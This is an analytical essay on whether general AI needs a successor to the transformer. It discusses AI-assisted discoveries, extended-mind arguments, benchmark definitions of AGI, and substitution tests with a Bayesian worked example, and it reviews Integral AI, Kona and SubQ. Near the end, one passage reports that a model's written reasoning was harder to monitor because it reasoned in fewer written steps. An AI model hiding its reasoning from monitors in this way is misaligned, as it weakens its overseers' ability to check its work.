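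Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and he said they had shared key findings with it. He told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that he worried Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication about the system.

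The match between the two findings doesn't settle the question, because two careful searches could both find the pattern if it is visible in public databases. Anthropic could provide better evidence by letting an independent auditor search Claude's training data for the Copenhagen group's sequences and terminology. Another test would be to repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before the group made its discovery, which Mestre places more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. If that version found the pattern, we would know that Claude didn't need the group's information. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the newer Claude might have used leaked information or the older version might be less capable.

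Even if Claude found the pattern independently, it may have done so by applying a known method very widely. The discovery could therefore be new to science without requiring a new way of reasoning. Anthropic has not established what the system does in nature, and outside scientists called the finding preliminary.

### From a new result to an architecture

The most striking case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge of Anthropic developed with Claude and released in November 2026. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct.

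A model could not have copied this proof from the literature, because mathematicians had been looking for one since 1859. But Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, so parts of the method are not new. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, one step of Stepanov's proof doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that no human yet fully understands the proof, so it is too early to say how much of the method is new.

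Results like these are strong evidence against the view that language models can only look things up. Their implications for transformers are less clear, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed the full architecture of its leading model. If Astra and Claude are transformers, then transformers can contribute to new mathematics, at least when combined with reasoning training and tools. If the models contain some other mechanism, a critic could argue that it made the difference.

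We can't tell from the discoveries which is true, because very different systems can produce new results. An ordinary program that checks billions of graphs may find a new counterexample without learning anything. Astra solved two conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't solve on the same budget, but that doesn't show which difference between the models mattered, and neither do their ARC-AGI-3 scores. Evidence of memorisation doesn't identify the architecture either, since any network that learns from a large body of text can store parts of it. To credit an architecture with a discovery, researchers would need a substitution test in which the conventional model repeatedly fails where the new one succeeds.

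## If a transformer with tools can do the work, is anything still missing?

When GPT-6 Astra disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, it could use a library of mathematics papers and a program that checked its proofs. We could credit the result to the model alone or to the whole system, including its tools. The choice matters because several of the faults critics find in transformers are faults of the model without tools. A frozen model retains nothing between tasks unless it can keep notes in a file. Running code also lets a transformer get past the formal limits on what it can compute in a single pass. If general intelligence can belong to the whole system, these faults don't show that AGI needs a new architecture.

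### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries, and looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Their principle is that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

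They take another example from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits.

Gertler, another philosopher, distinguishes the claim that processing can happen outside the brain, for instance in a calculator that someone always carries, from the more contentious claim that beliefs can be outside it. An AI agent's code interpreter resembles the calculator and its notes resemble the notebook, so someone could accept one as part of the system and reject the other.

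Clark and Chalmers count only some of what a person can look up as part of that person's mind. They list four features of Otto's notebook, though they are unsure whether the last is necessary. The table applies these features to an AI agent.

| Feature | Agent's own notes | Web search | Strategy written by the harness's designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user consults it whenever it is relevant | If the harness loads them | Only if the model decides to search | Yes |
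| The information is easy to get | If the harness finds the right note | Often | Yes |
| The user trusts it automatically | Usually | Not safely | Usually |
| It is there because the user accepted it earlier | Yes | No | No |

By these standards, an agent's notes have the best claim to be part of the agent, but only if the harness retrieves them reliably. In the experiment by Lenton and colleagues, the harness showed a model the right note only about a quarter of the time, and a notebook that unreliable would be of little use to Otto.

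Clark and Chalmers argue that reliable access to an outside resource is enough to make it part of our thinking, though they have some sympathy with the objection that real thinking is only what we can take with us anywhere. If people could plug a memory module into their brains, we would count it as part of their thinking while it was connected.

Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that human memory reconstructs and checks what it stores, while a notebook just keeps it. An AI agent can revise its notes, so the question for agents is how well they do it. The bigger difficulty is that Otto can already decide what to write down, when to look it up and what to do with the answer. His example therefore supports the claim that a transformer with notes has a memory, but doesn't show that the transformer can use it intelligently.

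### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) goes further and questions the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He expects general ability to come from a growing collection of AI services. He sees agents as one kind of product in this collection, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves" (quoted on the EA Forum).

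The collection of services could be general even if no single service were. According to the abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, the services can include "the service of developing new services". If no existing service can handle a task, a development service builds one that can. Similarly, no employee can do every job in a company, but the company can train or hire people for new ones.

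AI has only partly developed like this. Companies now use the same large model for programming, translation and legal research, rather than a separate service for each. In 2025, Drexler suggested in *AI Prospects* that being a generalist would itself become a specialised role. The start-up Noeri, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, claims that a small model can beat leading models by directing a team of other models and tools. But if the team includes large transformers, most of the general ability may come from them.

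People also depend on a larger system. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human intelligence rests on a "collective brain" because knowledge accumulates over generations. A person who grew up without language or teaching would do badly on most intelligence tests. A language model has already absorbed much of this knowledge in training, so testing it without any support seems less unfair than testing such a person.

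### Are long contexts and search only workarounds?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI whose own mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many different tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

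GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Neither model got any points for storing new long-term memories, or any of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to mask a weakness. They argue that long contexts take a lot of compute and can't hold days or weeks of experience. They also argue that retrieval masks the fact that models can't reliably recall what is in their weights and have no lasting memory of their own experience.

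If we counted notes and search as part of GPT-5, and both worked perfectly, it would gain at most 10 points for memory and 4 for accuracy, bringing its score to 71. Those 14 points are about a third of the 43 it was missing. Most of the rest were for vision, hearing, speed and working memory. These scores are a year old, and newer models would probably do better on several abilities.

The memory questions themselves don't require the memory to be in the weights. In one, the AI must name a person it met yesterday, and in another, it must apply a formatting standard from earlier in the week. An assistant with a searchable record of its conversations could answer many of these, so its score would depend on what the grader allowed it to use.

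Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, instead doubts that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90 and still be severely limited by amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

They object to workarounds partly because they predict that workarounds will fail on long tasks, and the evidence on that is mixed. Fang and colleagues found that retrieved notes gave less accurate answers than changed weights at first, but more accurate ones after about twenty sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a modest remedy, an adapter that developers can attach to an ordinary transformer and that keeps changing with experience.

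ARC Prize's position is easier to reconcile with the systems view than it first appears. *ARC-AGI-3* compares an official test to a person walking into the testing centre with no briefing and no external tools, but it mainly objects to help designed for the task. A blank notebook isn't designed for the task, and ARC Prize now also tests models with their providers' general memory features.

### Fixed architecture and changeable knowledge

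Notes may repair an architecture or merely add information, depending on what counts as architecture. In the early 1980s, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a test for this in the human mind. A mental process depends on knowledge if new information changes how it works in a way that makes sense given that information. If a person's beliefs and goals can't change the process, it belongs to the fixed architecture.

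Pylyshyn applied this to mental images. In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, people memorised a map of an island and then imagined moving between places on it. They took longer when the places were further apart, which Kosslyn saw as evidence that the mind holds images in something like a spatial medium. When Pylyshyn asked people to use a mental map to judge the compass direction of one place from another, distance no longer affected how long they took. He concluded that the delay in Kosslyn's experiments came from what people know about moving across real maps. Kosslyn disagreed, and the dispute lasted for decades.

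We can use the same method on a language model. GPT-5.5 scored zero on an ARC-AGI-3 game that it mistook for Breakout. If telling the model about its mistake made it play well, the problem would be a lack of knowledge.

A prompt can't change a network's weights but further training can, so a failure that survives every prompt might still disappear after retraining. Only a failure that survives new prompts and then new training on the same network is good evidence against the transformer. Similarly, the rule in a harness that selects which notes an agent sees acts as part of the agent's fixed architecture, unless the agent can rewrite the rule, in which case the rule is something it can learn.

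### Does systematic thinking need symbols?

In 1988, Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the idea of a fixed architecture to criticise neural networks. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and called this property systematicity. A symbolic system can handle both sentences because it has a symbol for each person, a symbol for loving and a rule for combining them. They argued that a neural network could learn one sentence without the other.

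They also argued that if a network behaved systematically by building symbols and rules, it would merely implement a symbolic machine, much as transistors implement a computer program. Critics such as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could write a rule that allows "John" as the one who loves but never as the one who is loved.

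Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested a standard transformer on this kind of problem in a 2023 *Nature* paper. The solver had to infer the meanings of invented words from a few examples. If "wif" meant a green circle and "fep" meant that the previous item appears three times, "wif fep" would mean three green circles. People got about 80% of the new combinations right. Lake and Baroni trained the transformer on 100,000 small tasks in which the meanings kept changing, so that it couldn't memorise them. It then did about as well as people and made some of the same mistakes.

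The network was a conventional transformer, so the improvement came from the training. But Lake and Baroni reported that it still failed to produce sequences longer than those in training or handle new kinds of sentence structure. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that such networks succeed only when training closely matches the test. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also say that they wanted to explain why people are always systematic, whereas this network needed the right practice to become so. However, children may get similar practice as they learn to talk.

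If the trained network contains something like symbols and rules, Fodor and Pylyshyn could call it a symbolic machine, even though an engineer built it by training a transformer. Their account of how thinking works could therefore be right without being a reason to replace the transformer.

### Marcus on Claude Code

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that the leading systems are already neurosymbolic, meaning they combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code has a central file of 3,167 lines, which he describes as largely a set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He adds that when a model calls a code interpreter, it is "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work".

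The if-then rules are weak evidence that a system is neurosymbolic, because nearly all software contains them. By that standard, any neural network in a phone app would count as neurosymbolic.

The code interpreter is a better example because it does part of the problem-solving. In Fox and colleagues' tests, Python accounted for most of what GPT-5.5 gained from a searchable log, although the model still had to write the programs. Other results are harder to interpret. Scientific American reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and 38.6% with tools. The tools could include web search, so some of the 13-point gain may have come from looking things up.

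Marcus also claims that Claude Code owes its quality to its neurosymbolic design and not to scaling, but he offers no experiment that separates the two. Someone could test this by running a much smaller model in the same software. If it wrote far worse programs, as seems likely, much of Claude Code's quality would be due to the larger model.

If we accept his definition, part of the dispute is about naming. One person might predict that a transformer with Python will reach AGI and another that neurosymbolic AI will, and both could have the same machine in mind. Marcus sees the labs' use of harnesses as "absolute vindication" of what he has argued for 30 years. His opponents can reply that the transformer is still there and that the symbolic part is ordinary software.

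They still disagree about what comes next. Marcus thinks neurosymbolic AI is only a starting point and that reliable systems will also need explicit knowledge, better reasoning and world models. He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which treats search as a workaround. These views are compatible if a system may use tools to calculate but not to remember. That distinction needs a defence, though, because people use paper both to calculate and to remember.

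### Three criteria for a whole system

We can investigate how general a system is without agreeing on what to call it. One useful criterion is who supplied the insight that solved a problem. In March 2026, Willison quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked on an open problem for several weeks before learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth contributed only the problem and a conjecture.

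To check how much Claude contributed, researchers could give it only the problem statement, with web access turned off, and repeat this several times. They could also give a weaker model all the guidance Claude received. If the weaker model succeeded too, much of the insight probably came from the guidance.

Another criterion is whether the same system transfers to unseen domains with no changes, including to its weights, because developers can prepare a system for a domain through training as well as through its harness. NVIDIA's AVO is hard to judge because its developers changed the tools that connect it to the task when it went from speeding up GPU software to playing ARC-AGI-3. That seems fair if the new tools only pass on what is on the screen and carry out moves, but not if they point out what matters. AVO's model, Opus 5, may also have trained on similar puzzles, so its success is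 only partial evidence of transfer.

The unseen domains should include some without clear right answers, such as teaching or negotiation. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work only where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback on whether they are right. Human reasoning also depends partly on the domain, so the paper overstates the contrast when it claims that people's reasoning isn't bound by domain knowledge. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people choose the wrong cards to test a rule about letters and numbers, but most choose correctly when a rule of the same form is about the legal drinking age.

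The third criterion, whether a system can build the tools it needs, matters most for Drexler's view, because a fixed set of services will eventually meet a task that none of them can do. In Lenton and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.3 Flash made much better use of its experience after the researchers told it to write, test and save programs. It could build the tools, but people had to tell it that doing so would help. GPT-5.5, by contrast, wrote its own simulator in one ARC-AGI-3 game without being asked. It still relied on Python and a log that others had provided, but people also rely on tools they didn't invent, and we don't count that against their intelligence.

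A harder test would leave out a tool that the task requires and provide only the means to build it. The system would have to notice what was missing, make it and check that it worked. If transformer-based systems kept failing at this after retraining, while a system with a different network succeeded in the same harness, the case for a new architecture would be much stronger.

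## How should a claim to have found the new architecture be tested?

Suppose a company announces a successor to the transformer and supports the claim with a high benchmark score. The new architecture may explain the score, but so may the training data or objective, extra computation at answer time, or a harness that people built for the task. The answers may also have leaked into the training data, or the system may have looked them up. Testers can tell these explanations apart by changing one part of the system at a time.

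### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the cheap tests, since a bad result may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

1. Before anyone runs a test, the company writes down which component is new, what it should improve, and what result would count as a failure.
2. Outside testers check the score on new tasks, including some from a domain the developers did not prepare for.
3. The testers run the new system and a strong conventional one in the same harness, with the same limits on attempts and computation. They then run both again without any search among candidate answers.
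4. The developers or an auditor replace the new component with a transformer of equal size, train it on the same data and tune it just as carefully.
5. They repeat that comparison at several sizes, and a group with no stake in the result trains both designs again.

Writing the claim down matters most when a company changes several things at once. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is developing new learning algorithms as well as architectures that scale better than transformers. If it announces a good result, the algorithms and the architectures will each need their own test.

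The substitution test should also be run in reverse, by putting the new component into the conventional system. Developers tune their data and training settings to suit their own component, so replacing it with a transformer can lower the score even if the component is no better. If the component also improves a system built for a transformer, this tuning is much less likely to explain its advantage.

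The table shows what should happen to the new system's lead over a conventional one if a single explanation accounts for all of it.

| Explanation | Equal transformer replaces the core | Both use the same harness | Neither uses search | Tasks come from an unseen domain | Both get more computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Lead disappears | Lead stays | Most of it stays | Some of it stays | Stays or grows |
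| Training data or objective | Stays | Stays | Most of it stays | Shrinks, especially if data was the cause | May shrink as the rival learns more |
| Test-time compute | Stays | Stays, unless the harness ran the search | Disappears | Stays where the system can check its answers | Disappears once both spend the same per answer |
| Human-built harness | Stays | Disappears | Shrinks if the harness ran the search | Shrinks if the help was specific to the task | May shrink as models need less help |
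| Leaked or retrieved answers | Stays | Stays if the answers are in the weights | Stays | Disappears | No steady trend |

Only the substitution test distinguishes architecture from all four rival explanations. Architecture and training predict similar results in most of the other columns, so a company could pass all the other tests because it had better data.

If the new network repeats its own layers, the repetition is part of the architecture, and testers shouldn't remove it as "search". But they must give the transformer that replaces the network as many repetitions. Otherwise they may credit the new design for a loop that a transformer could use just as well, as happened at first with HRM.

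### Which results would count against the architecture?

The clearest negative result is a tie between the new design and the equally tuned transformer. How close the scores must be to count as a tie depends on the size of the test. If two systems each solve about half of 120 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. A lead that shrank steadily as both models grew, or that appeared only on tasks like those in the new model's training data, would also count against the architecture.

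Other disappointing results are less damaging. A design that starts behind may still improve faster with scale. A tie in average loss can hide an advantage in a specific ability, so the company should name that ability in advance. A design that fails outside its intended domain may still be better within it, though the failure would refute a claim that it is general.

### A worked example with invented numbers

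Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change our confidence. Let the claim be that the company's architecture is better than the transformer and will stay better at larger scale. For each result,

new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

Suppose a claim to have found the new architecture starts with a 5% probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. Assume also that a high score has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, because better training or a good harness can also produce one. A high score then multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 1.5 to 19, which raises the probability to about 7%.

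| Result | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Our confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Passed substitution test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 39% |
| Steeper scaling curve that others replicate | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 88% |

The high score, which attracts most of the publicity, hardly changes our confidence in the claim. Companies rarely announce bad scores, so we would expect to see a good one whether or not the claim is true. If the architecture failed the substitution test, our confidence would fall from 7% to under 2%. If it passed but the curve was no steeper, our confidence would rise to about 21%.

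The calculation multiplies the ratios, which is valid only if 0.6 and 0.05 are still the right probabilities after the architecture has passed the substitution test, and they may not be. If the developers tuned the transformer badly, that alone could make the new design win the substitution test and appear to have a steeper curve. If this raises the probability of seeing the steeper curve when the claim is false from 0.05 to 0.3, the ratio falls from 12 to 2 and the final probability falls from 88% to 56%. A replication helps much more if the second group builds and tunes its own transformer.

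The final probability also depends on the starting one. Someone who began at 1% would reach only 59% after the same three results, even if the tests were independent. None of these percentages is the probability that AGI *needs* the architecture.

### What the company has to disclose

To repeat the substitution test, outsiders need enough detail to rebuild the architecture, along with its size, the computation used to train it and how much tuning each design received. They also need to know whether training began from another model's weights and how closely the training data resembled the benchmark. To judge the score, they need the harness, the tools, the number of attempts, the method for choosing a final answer and the total cost.

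The company should also identify the system it compares itself with, and report results separately for tasks that guided the design and tasks that did not. For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes Frostbite, a processor that the start-up Architect Labs says its AI agents designed. In simulation, Frostbite delivered 6.02 times the performance per watt of a conventional core on the ten workloads that Architect Labs used to tune it, but 3.83 times on 15 that it had held back. The separate results show that tuning inflated the lead. But Architect Labs did not name the conventional core, so readers can't tell whether it was a strong rival.

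A company that wants to keep its design secret could let an independent auditor run the tests. Sarma and colleagues recommend that funders support permanent evaluation groups outside the leading laboratories, with strict control over who sees the held-out questions. They also suggest tests that generate questions at run time, so that there is no fixed set of answers to leak.

### What an API can show

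Many outsiders can only send a model inputs and receive its outputs through an API. That is enough to check its score on new tasks, run it in a different harness and vary its reasoning effort.

Testers can also look for signs of the mechanism a company claims. If computation grows in proportion to the length of the input, then doubling a long input should roughly double the response time. If a model has only a fixed-size memory, its recall of arbitrary facts should get worse as they accumulate. To check whether a model retains what it learns from experience, testers can teach it something in one session and ask about it in another.

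These signs can't identify an architecture. A provider can speed up long inputs by using more processors, and it can imitate lasting learning by saving notes. The API may also run a search procedure or several cooperating models, so testers may not be measuring a single network. API tests are therefore better at refuting claims than at confirming them. For example, if a model is said to keep learning but remembers nothing the next day, it has failed the test, whatever its design.

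### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

In December 2025, Integral AI, a Tokyo company led by former Google researchers, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". The company's three conditions for AGI are that a system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar domains without existing datasets or human help, do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and use no more energy than a person needs to learn the same skill.

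The energy condition is demanding. A person's body uses about 100 watts, so learning to drive in 20 hours takes about 2 kilowatt-hours. A graphics processor that draws one kilowatt would use that much in two hours. But it is unclear whether the energy used for the model's or the person's earlier learning counts.

The announcement contains no energy measurements, test scores or comparison with another system. Integral AI says robots learned new skills in real environments without supervision, but it doesn't name the skills or give a success rate. A company with an ordinary robot-learning system could have made the same announcement, so it should barely change anyone's confidence in the claim.

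Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI’s Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, was much more impressed after interviewing Tarifi, the company's chief executive. Tarifi described a world model that is built on abstract concepts, generates its own training data, consolidates its memories by "dreaming" and updates its weights without catastrophic forgetting. If all this works, the system changes the training data and the learning rule as well as the network, so a good result wouldn't show which change mattered.

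A model that changes its own weights doesn't necessarily have a new architecture. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which an existing open model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

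Integral AI could make its claim testable without revealing its design. An outside tester would choose a manual skill on the day of the test and record every attempt, all the energy used and any human help. The tester would then retest the robot's older skills. To find out whether the architecture was responsible for the results, the company would also have to put a transformer of equal size in the same robot with the same learning loop.

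### Kona and Sudoku

In early 2026, Logical Intelligence introduced Kona 1.0, an energy-based model. "Energy" is a score for a complete candidate answer, and it is low when the parts of the answer fit together. The system searches for an answer with low energy. This changes the training objective and how the system produces an answer, but the network that calculates the score could still be a transformer.

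The company's main demonstration was a set of Sudoku contests against leading language models. According to *A Yann LeCun–Linked Startup Charts a New Path to AGI*, the language models were not allowed to write code, because they could have used it to solve the puzzles by brute force. That rule is reasonable if the aim is to compare networks without tools, but Kona also uses computation at answer time to search for a low-energy answer, so the contest doesn't test its network alone. A better comparison would be with a small transformer that has a trained loop and has been trained on many Sudokus, since models of that kind already do well on hard ones.

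Eve Bodnia, who runs Logical Intelligence, said that Kona shows "the first credible signs of AGI" if general intelligence means reasoning across domains, learning from error and improving without retraining for each task. Sudoku has one fixed set of rules, so it can't test reasoning across domains. SpaceDaily also quotes her as saying that AGI will need several kinds of model, including language models, so by her account Kona would work alongside transformers rather than replace them.

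### SubQ has more evidence

Subquadratic, a Miami start-up, doesn't present its model as AGI, but outsiders have tested its claim about architecture in more detail. *Introducing SubQ* calls the company's model, SubQ, the first large language model with a "fully subquadratic architecture", in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the context. Pure Mamba models also have this property, so "first" is doubtful. SubQ replaces ordinary attention with SSA, which selects the most relevant pairs of tokens and computes attention only for those.

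Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh tested this for Appen, a company that evaluates AI systems, in *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (2026). Subquadratic let them review the key code and run it alongside a fast implementation of ordinary attention.

| Context length | Ordinary attention | SSA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 142 trillion operations | 18 trillion | 7.9-fold |
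| 1 million tokens | 9,095 trillion operations | 145 trillion | 62.8-fold |

When the context grew eightfold, full attention needed 64 times the computation and SSA needed eight times. At a million tokens, full attention took 21.4 seconds and SSA took 381 milliseconds. This is good evidence that SSA is faster and needs less computation than full attention on long texts. However, SSA wasn't compared with the hybrids and other sparse methods that already reduce this computation.

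Subquadratic advertises its work as "Rewriting the Scaling Laws of AI", but the scaling Appen measured is how the computation needed for attention grows with the length of a text. Appen's list of tests includes nothing on how the model's error falls with more training computation.

The testers had only API access to SubQ when they measured its abilities. SubQ scored 86.2% on a test of finding eight targets in up to a million tokens. It also solved 81.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh infer that sparse attention doesn't reduce quality on complex tasks. To show that, they would need to test the same model with ordinary attention, which might have scored higher.

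Subquadratic could probably build this comparison at modest cost. TechDefused's *Subquadratic claims to have solved the efficiency problem in large language models* reports that the company started from the weights of an open Qwen model instead of training from scratch. It could give a second copy of those weights the same further training but keep the original attention. Testing both versions on short programming tasks would show how much quality, if any, SSA loses on those tasks in exchange for saving computation.

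Replacing attention changes a model's architecture wherever its weights came from. TechDefused therefore goes too far when it concludes from the Qwen weights that SubQ is an optimised version of an existing model and not a new architecture. But much of SubQ's programming ability may come from Qwen's training, and the training data may have included the fixes for public software problems.

Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) later added tests of business tasks and graduate-level reasoning in *Technical Benchmark Brief*, again at Subquadratic's request. More scores like these can show that SubQ is capable, but not why. In terms of the Bayesian example, SubQ has the high score and some direct evidence of efficiency, but still needs the substitution test and the training curve.

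### When nobody outside knows the design

At its launch, SubQ did better than the leading commercial models at finding several targets in a long text. eWeek's *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks* gives its score as 83, compared with 78 for Anthropic's Opus and 39 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 96.3% for Astra on contexts of 512,000 to a million tokens, the range in which SubQ scored 86.2%. The two tests may have differed. Even if they were the same, we couldn't say whether ordinary attention had overtaken a new design, because OpenAI has not disclosed what kind of attention Astra uses.

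OpenAI attributes Astra to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That list omits architecture but doesn't rule out a new one, since developers can pretrain almost any network. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, gives a reason for the company's secrecy. He says the research ideas in the models "will leak" if the company shares them widely, even if its partners sign confidentiality agreements.

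Shorter written reasoning is not enough to show that a model has a new architecture. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. A critic of transformers might suspect a new network with more latent reasoning, but an ordinary transformer might also need fewer written steps if it had more layers or if its training rewarded short reasoning.

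Tests on new tasks can make some explanations less likely. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen the older flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol scored 5.5%. The new set may be harder, but Astra kept a large lead, so leaked answers probably don't explain its advantage over Sol, though the other explanations remain possible.

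Neither side can therefore claim Astra's gains as support for its view. Disclosing Astra's design might not settle the matter either, because the line between a transformer and its successor has become less clear. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists the published design of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which combines a form of linear attention with a sparse form of ordinary attention. If Astra had a similar design, the two sides could still disagree about whether it was an improved transformer or a successor.

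Sometimes outsiders can't test the model. In *AI #192*, thezvi complained that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader on a benchmark index before outsiders could use it.

A laboratory could settle much of this without publishing its design or telling competitors much about how it works. It could train a well-tuned standard transformer at several sizes, report how many times as much computation the transformer needed to match the new model's loss, and let an auditor check the result. A ratio close to 1 at every size would mean the new design hadn't made training more efficient, though it might still have abilities that don't show up in average loss. A ratio that kept growing with size would be the best evidence yet for the transformer's critics.
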